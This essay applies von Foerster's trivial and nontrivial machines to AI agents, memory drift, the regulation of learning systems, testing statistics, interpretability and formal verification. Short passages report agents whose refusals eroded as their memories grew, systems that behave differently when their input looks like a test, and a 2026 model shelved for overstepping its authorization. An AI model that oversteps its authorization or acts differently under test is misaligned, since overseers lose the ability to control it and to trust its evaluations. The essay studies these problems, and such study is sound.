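Opening a new chat clears the transcript, but some systems keep notes about the user or earlier tasks and put the ones that seem relevant into the context. The model is still a fixed function of its context, but the user no longer knows everything in that context, and a new chat is no longer a full reset. Tools add more state. An *agent*, a language model that acts through other programs, may edit files that stay edited after the conversation ends. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow because the world has changed, regardless of what the user has typed.

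Stored memory can turn an agent's chance choices into a habit. Suppose an agent often meets a task that it can do equally well by two methods. It keeps a note of each method it has used, starting with one note for each, and chooses each method with probability proportional to its number of notes. This is a mathematical model called Pólya's urn. After a thousand tasks, every split between the two methods, from 0 and 1,000 to 1,000 and 0, is equally likely. About one agent in five will have used the same method at least nine times out of ten, even though all the agents started with identical weights and identical notes. An observer who meets one of these agents late will see a settled preference that began with a few random choices.

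Experiments with real agents point in a similar direction. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that when a new task resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce an output similar to the stored output, so mistakes in the records spread to later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) studied agents that improve themselves in several ways, including by accumulating memories of their own work. Some became less likely to refuse harmful requests as their memories grew, although their weights had not changed and nobody had tried to corrupt them. Both studies used test tasks, so they show that such drift can happen but not how common it is in ordinary use.

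### When the weights change

During training, the weights become the internal state. Each step computes slightly different weights from the current weights and some training text. The rule for these changes stays the same, as *g* does in von Foerster's equations.

In *Von Foerster meets Kohonen*, Honkela (2005) connected the distinction between trivial and nontrivial machines with the self-organizing map, a learning network developed by the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen. The map sorts inputs into groups without being given labels for them. Honkela suggested it as a way to put some of von Foerster's ideas into practice, particularly his view that learners construct what they learn.

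A stripped-down map with two units shows how learning makes it nontrivial. Unit A starts at 0 and unit B at 10. Each input goes to the nearest unit, which then moves halfway towards it. (In a real map, neighbouring units move too, and the steps get smaller over time.)

| Input | Goes to | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | B | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | A | 3 | 14 |

The input 6 goes to B the first time and to A the second. If the learning stops then, 6 will always go to A, and the map becomes a trivial machine. A language model changes in the same way when its developer ends training and releases it.

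The example also counts against a distinction the French thinker Edgar Morin drew in *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, where he used von Foerster's terms to call artificial machines trivial and living beings nontrivial. The lamp is already an exception, and an artificial network that learns is a more interesting one.

Such a network does not learn in the way von Foerster described in *Lethology*, where the learner gains internal states. Paul points out that a network has a finite number of weights, each with a finite number of digits, so it has finitely many possible states. Training moves the network from one of these states to another without adding any. An agent that keeps adding notes to a growing store is closer to what von Foerster had in mind, as long as it has storage space left.

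Developers may also change a model after release, and users may not notice until the answers differ. Paul recounts a study in which researchers from Stanford and Berkeley gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023. GPT-4 correctly distinguished prime numbers from composite ones 84 per cent of the time in March and 51 per cent in June, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix. The older GPT-3.5 improved. A user who asked GPT-4 the same question in both months and got different answers might have thought her own messages had changed a hidden state, when in fact the company had replaced the machine.

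Paul also discusses training new models on text that older models wrote. He cites *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), which found that models lose information over successive rounds of such training. He compares this to the cycles of von Foerster's closed machines and calls such a cycle a "strange attractor". Unlike a cycle, however, a strange attractor never exactly repeats, and Paul himself mentions a simpler explanation for the loss, which is that variance shrinks, as it does in photocopies of photocopies.

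The shrinkage comes from sampling. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, computes their variance by dividing by 100, uses the result to draw the next 100, and so on. The variance falls by 1 per cent a round on average, and after a hundred rounds the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original. Rare values disappear because small samples tend to miss them. This process depends on chance, whereas the four-letter machine reaches its cycle deterministically.

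People are also part of the loop. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, draws on cybernetics to argue that "AI adapts to us as we adapt to it". Developers adjust a model's weights in response to people's ratings of its answers, but between these adjustments the user does most of the adapting. A user who has learned from a few bad answers to put all her requirements in the first message will get better results from a model whose weights have not changed.

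## Freezing, testing and inspecting AI systems to predict their behaviour

A regulator who approves an AI system has to judge how it will behave for years, which is much easier if the system can't change. By 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed several medical programs based on machine learning to go on sale, and these had typically stopped learning before they reached patients.

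### Locked algorithms

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines an algorithm as "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The paper describes a locked algorithm as applying a fixed function, such as a look-up table, decision tree or complex classifier, to its inputs. This is von Foerster's trivial machine, y = f(x), with the added condition that use does not change the algorithm.

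The extra condition, that use must not alter the algorithm, rules out the doorbell with the hidden counter, which is trivial but changes at every ring. A regulator has good reason to be stricter than von Foerster, because no number of identical rings can prove that the counter will never affect the sound.

Suppose a locked program, which no longer learns, finds 92 per cent of the tumours in 5,000 test scans. A hospital that installs it gets the same program that the testers examined, so the figure still applies to similar scans five years later. A doctor who gets a strange result can send the scan to the manufacturer, whose engineers will get the same result. If the program had kept learning, it might no longer give that result, and the engineers could not easily tell which version she had used. According to *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*,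 an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, European assessments of medical devices traditionally centred on reproducing the same result under the same conditions.

A frozen program's warnings can become less reliable when it is used on different patients. For example, a locked test might correctly flag 90 per cent of people who have a disease and correctly clear 90 per cent of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, 69 per cent of the people it flags are ill. If a family practice where only 2 per cent of patients have the disease starts using the test, the program still computes the same function, but only 16 per cent of the people it flags are ill. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, which the agency offers as education and not as guidance, includes the term "data drift" for changes in the inputs that a released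 model receives.

A program that kept learning might adjust to the family practice. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), a paper by the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen and others, calls the regulator's choice the "update problem". The regulator can authorize only the version it has examined, which gives up much of the benefit of machine learning, or it can authorize a program that will turn into a different one after the examination.

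### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA addresses this by approving a plan for the changes together with the device. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained what the agency expects. The current version is dated August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and check each one, and weighs the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

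The 2024 text covers both manual changes and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that manufacturers should also state whether a change will be the same everywhere or vary by hospital or patient. If changes vary, two hospitals that bought the same device could have devices that behave differently a year later.

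In von Foerster's notation, a regulator approves one rule *f* when approving a locked device, but a regulator who approves a plan for future changes accepts a whole family of rules and limits *g*, the rule for moving between them. When another manufacturer seeks clearance for a device because it resembles one with such a plan, the law requires a comparison with the original version, before any of the planned changes.

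The weak spot is the check that each new version has to pass. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer release any retrained version of its software that finds at least 380 of 400 known tumours (95 per cent). A version that actually finds only 93 per cent of tumours will pass about 7 per cent of the time by luck. If the software produces twenty such versions and each is tested on a fresh set of 400 tumours, the chance that at least one passes is about 77 per cent. A check that is reasonable for one update can therefore be much too lenient for a system that updates itself every week. A plan has to limit the number of attempts or make the check stricter as attempts accumulate.

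### Learning systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must put them through an assessment against the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Recital 128* explains the exception for systems that "continue to 'learn'" after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them beforehand and the original assessment covered them.

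Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from who turns out to be a good employee. If it starts by ranking applicants from one town at the bottom, the firm hires none of them, so the program never receives evidence of how they would have performed. The ranking then becomes what von Foerster called an eigen-behaviour, a stable pattern produced by the program and the firm together, and nobody could tell from the firm's records alone whether it was correct.

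These rules do not yet apply to the systems they concern. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus rewrote another paragraph of Article 43 but did not change the one on learning systems. It also allows the Commission to limit the requirements of Article 15, among others, for products already subject to equivalent or stricter safety law. So it will be some time before anyone knows how closely assessors will examine a provider's account of what its system may learn.

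Customers and other firms also change systems after release, and a firm whose change makes a system high-risk may become its legal provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, discusses this among other problems. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failures and give it technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not for high-risk use.

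### Learned and learning aircraft systems

The Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, which engineers train beforehand and which stays the same in flight, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Engineers can check learned AI before it flies. They may collect data from flights to train a better version, but that version must pass its own safety assessment before it goes into an aircraft.

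The FAA acknowledges that nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the assessment would have to cover the learning process. It treats this as a research topic and mentions constant monitoring or repeated certification as possibilities. The agency worries that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something true of only one airport, and become less safe than the version the engineers approved.

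A certified table can replace the trained program only if the table is small. Even learned AI, which is frozen after training, does not fit the usual method of certification, in which engineers derive each detailed requirement from a more general one. The FAA points out that the detailed requirement for a trained network is the network itself, which consists of thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and no engineer can trace a particular weight back to a purpose. Freezing the network preserves all of its behaviour, including any faults nobody has found.

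### What a frozen system can still do

An AI system whose model weights are frozen can still change its answers if it keeps notes. Suppose such a system advises nurses on doses. On Monday a nurse asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, and the system answers 300 milligrams, at 15 milligrams per kilogram. On Tuesday a doctor mentions that her ward uses 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the system stores a note. On Wednesday the nurse asks the same question, and the system answers 200 milligrams.

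As with chat programs, whether this one is locked depends on what counts as its input. The nurse's question alone has had two results, but the question together with the notes has only one. The Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures, under *deterministic algorithm*, gives the widest definition, in which the input to an algorithm with state is everything since it started. By that definition, any deterministic program gives the same result for the same input, however much it learns. The first half of the FDA's definition would therefore exclude none of them, and only the second half, that the algorithm does not change with use, could exclude any.

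The FDA glossary has the same gap. It says a locked model gives the same output because nobody can update its parameters or configuration. Chat programs normally have fixed weights, but their output varies because they choose their words at random. It is also unclear whether a stored note belongs to a program's "configuration". European law may cover more, since the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which the program with the notes does. CERRE also warns that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to determine.

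Regulators could demand that manufacturers freeze more than the weights, by also fixing the instructions that precede every conversation, erasing all notes after each use, and removing access to the web. Erasing the notes would reliably reset the system and restore much of what the locked definition is meant to guarantee. But the ward would have to repeat its dosing rule every morning, and a chat program that forgot an hour of despairing messages could not respond to them. Resetting between uses would also leave the history within each conversation, and the models Laban and colleagues tested did much worse when they received the same instruction in pieces. A frozen system is a fixed function of its history, but someone still has to find out what that function does.

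### Three thousand clean runs

Testing has one great advantage over the methods of the automata theorists, which is that it does not need a state bound. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is

(1 − p)^n

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.0497, and it is lower still if the failure rate is higher. A tester who sees 3,000 runs without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The calculation is the same for a push-button lamp and for a language model with 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. It also works when the system makes random choices, and the tester does not need to know how the system works.

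The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the safety demanded. The last column is for a tester who runs a thousand copies at once, with each run taking an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 342 years |

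The last row has a real counterpart in American aviation guidance, under which failures that could destroy an airliner should be about as rare as one in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish this for software. The FAA wants to begin with AI whose failure would have minor consequences, so that it and the industry gain experience before they turn to systems that require the strictest evidence. At the other end of the table, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows a thousand failures a day if a million people each use the system once a day.

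The result also depends on the runs being independent, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. If the tester wrote 30 different tasks and ran each one 100 times, she has 3,000 runs but only 30 tasks, and she can conclude only that the system regularly fails on fewer than about 10 per cent of such tasks. If an agent carries its notes from one run to the next, she may have only one long run with 3,000 parts. An agent that formed a good habit in the first few tasks would pass the rest, while another copy with the same weights might form a bad one.

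The tested histories also have to resemble those that will occur in use. Suppose a chat program never fails in conversations of up to fifty messages, but fails in 30 per cent of longer ones. Only 2 per cent of real conversations are that long. A tester who runs 3,000 ten-message conversations will see no failures and will report a rate below 0.1 per cent, though the true rate among users is 0.6 per cent. If she had drawn her 3,000 from real conversations, about 60 would have been long and she would have expected 18 failures. Tests can mislead in the same way if a system behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

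In a 2024 study, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks like those in language models on sequences of turns from New York taxi journeys. The networks then produced legal routes almost every time. When the researchers forced one of them off its chosen route at about one turn in a hundred, the share of valid journeys fell to about two thirds. The network had not learned a coherent map. The researchers checked this with an idea from automata theory, that two histories ending at the same street corner should allow exactly the same continuations. In the network, they often did not. Ordinary test journeys had not revealed the problem because they rarely include a forced detour.

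Finally, a test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If a developer fixes a fault after 2,900 clean runs and one failure, the 2,900 runs do not count as evidence about the new version without some argument that the fix changed nothing else.

### Two cases from 2026

These limits matter most for systems that work alone for a long time. If one run takes a week, 3,000 runs take 57 years on a single copy. Even if the developer can run 3,000 copies at once, a week of work contains far more decisions than a short conversation, so an early difference has far more ways to grow. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had shown problems during internal use. Internal use is in one respect a better test than a prepared set of tasks, because staff bring real files, interruptions and half-finished instructions to the system. But people doing their jobs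 don't keep track of which situations they have tested, and the system is already acting on real files.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authorization. The company found the problem and acted on it before release, as defenders of such tests say is possible.

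The two cases also show that a failure in testing is conclusive in a way that a success never is. If a model oversteps its authorization in 5 of 200 runs, the developer knows that it can do so, and anyone who doubts this can rerun the same histories. If it oversteps in none of the 200, the developer knows only that it probably does so in fewer than 1.5 per cent of similar runs. Failing a test is therefore a stronger reason to hold a system back than passing is to release it.

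### Opening the machine

AI developers are in a position between von Foerster's outside observer, who sees only inputs and outputs, and the builder, who knows the rules. They have every weight of the network, which together completely specify *f*, but a training procedure produced those weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them what the network will do. Unlike the outside observer, the developers have the full table, but they lack a short description of it.

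Researchers have shown that, at least for small networks, information beyond the inputs and outputs can explain the internal dynamics of a system developed from data. The FAA had earlier said that no such information exists.

Some researchers look for the internal states of a known machine inside a network. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on letters from a random source with three hidden states. The network saw only the letters. The best possible predictor of such a source has to track the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The point moves as each letter arrives, and for this source the points it can reach form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in the network's internal activity, using only a linear map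 from that activity to the triangle. They had recovered the probabilities that a perfect predictor would track.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained language models to work out the order of a few objects after a series of swaps. The task is to simulate a finite-state machine whose states are the possible orders, 6 for three objects and 120 for five. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combines the swaps in groups, then combines the results. The other first checks whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the orders, and then combines the swaps in groups. Models that learned the first method did better on sequences longer than those in training. So two models with equally good scores can be different machines, and knowing which method a model uses helps to predict where it will fail.

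Work on large commercial models is less complete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported tracing the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity corresponding to "Texas", a word that was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the activity for "California", the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This intervention gives much stronger evidence that the activity influenced the answer than a correlation would. But the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covered one prompt.

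### Extracting a transition table

An observer who can see inside a network can build a substitute for the teacher in Angluin's method. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav did this in 2018 for recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. They answered the learner's questions about single sequences by running the network. To check the learner's guess about the whole table, they divided the possible lists into regions, treated each region as a state, and compared the resulting machine with the guess. If the two differed, either the guess was wrong or the regions were too coarse, and running the network again showed which.

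The method found faults that testing had missed. One of their networks had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on its test examples. The extraction quickly showed that the network also accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign.

Transformers have no such compact list of states, since they look back over the whole context. Yifan Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reported in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) that models which write out their intermediate steps contain something very like a finite-state machine. For each state of the task, they found a set of units late in the network that identified it with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. The tasks were small and artificial, and the researchers already knew which machine to look for. Nobody has a list of states to check against for a general-purpose model, and no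 one could read a table of its behaviour even if someone could extract it.

### Proving what a network cannot do

Formal verification tries to prove that a network will never do a certain thing for any input in a given range. A very small network shows how. It takes two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)
y = h₁ + h₂

To find whether *y* can exceed 1, we look at which units are "on", meaning above zero. Each unit can reach 1 on its own, but this doesn't mean that *y* can reach 2.

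| Units on | Formula for y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ only | a + b − 1 | 1 |
| h₂ only | a − b | 1 |
| both | 2a − 1 | 1 |

Four lines of algebra show that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs. Three thousand test runs without exceeding 1 would only have put an upper limit on how often it does.

But the number of cases doubles with each unit. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied this kind of reasoning to networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, whose designers wanted to replace a table of more than two gigabytes with something that would fit on board. Each of the 45 networks had 300 hidden units, which makes 2 × 10^90 combinations. Their program, Reluplex, avoided nearly all of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It proved several safety properties and found inputs for which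 some networks violated other properties. It ran out of time on a few questions. The researchers also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

Later tools are much faster. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the yearly competition for such programs, can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. At that size, each proof covers only slight variations of one input. It might show, for example, that no slight change in the brightness of a particular photograph's pixels will change how the network classifies it.

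In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to use an understanding of how a network works to shorten proofs about its behaviour. Their transformers had a single layer and picked the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and a better understanding gave tighter guarantees. But small, patternless irregularities in the weights added up and weakened the short proofs. These networks have roughly ten thousand weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

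### Undecidable in general

Some writers use a theorem to argue that the difficulty is one of principle. In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. "Nontrivial" here is unrelated to von Foerster's use of the word and means only that some programs have the property and others don't.

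No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "harm". If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever stops. We would write a new program, Q, that runs P with its output suppressed, then prints "harm" if P finishes. Q prints "harm" exactly when P stops, so checking Q would tell us whether P stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program. The same argument works for nearly any property of what a program does.

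In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this kind to conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will harm people. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues used Rice's theorem to conclude that nobody can decide for an arbitrary model whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy what its designers want.

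Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for arbitrary programs, but people regularly prove things about particular ones. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system called seL4, some 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. They could do this because they wrote the code with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson from their own theorem. They propose that designers build systems from parts they have already proved to be aligned, rather than train a model and then ask whether it is aligned. They also propose that every system must be certain to stop.

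A proof can cover a system with an unverified part. Suppose a neural network that no one understands chooses the doses in an insulin pump, and a final step reduces any dose above 10 units to 10 units. Then the pump never gives more than 10 units at a time, whatever its history and however the network learns. This doesn't show that 10 units is ever the right dose.

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, but a frozen network with a limited context is a finite machine. Each step takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so anyone could in principle answer any question about its next token by trying every context. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, ICLR 2025) studies the problem of determining whether any input leads a transformer to accept. The problem is undecidable if the network calculates with perfect precision on inputs of any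 length. It becomes decidable if the network rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but in some of these cases it is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, or faster.

This reverses von Foerster's confusion between "in principle" and "for all practical reasons". He treated a very long search as an impossible one. The defenders of verification can show that the question about a frozen model can be answered in principle, but they still have 10^5,000,000 contexts to search. As with hidden machines, it helps if the system has structure that lets one step of reasoning settle a huge number of cases. The collision-avoidance networks have such structure because they are small, and seL4 has it because its developers built it in. So far nobody has found much of it in a large language model.

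An agent with tools may not be finite in any useful sense either. If it can write programs, run them and store the results without a fixed limit, predicting it also requires predicting those programs, which can be of any kind. Rice's theorem then applies to the whole agent, even though its network is frozen and finite. A designer can restore the bound by limiting storage and running time, and can make that bound useful by limiting what the agent's programs may do.

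A proof also needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. This was possible for the drones because five numbers describe a situation (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), and "too close" can be defined as a range of those numbers. No one has such a formula for a reply that makes a desperate person's situation worse. Until someone does, a developer can prove that a chat program's replies never exceed a certain length or never contain a certain word, but has to test for the rest.
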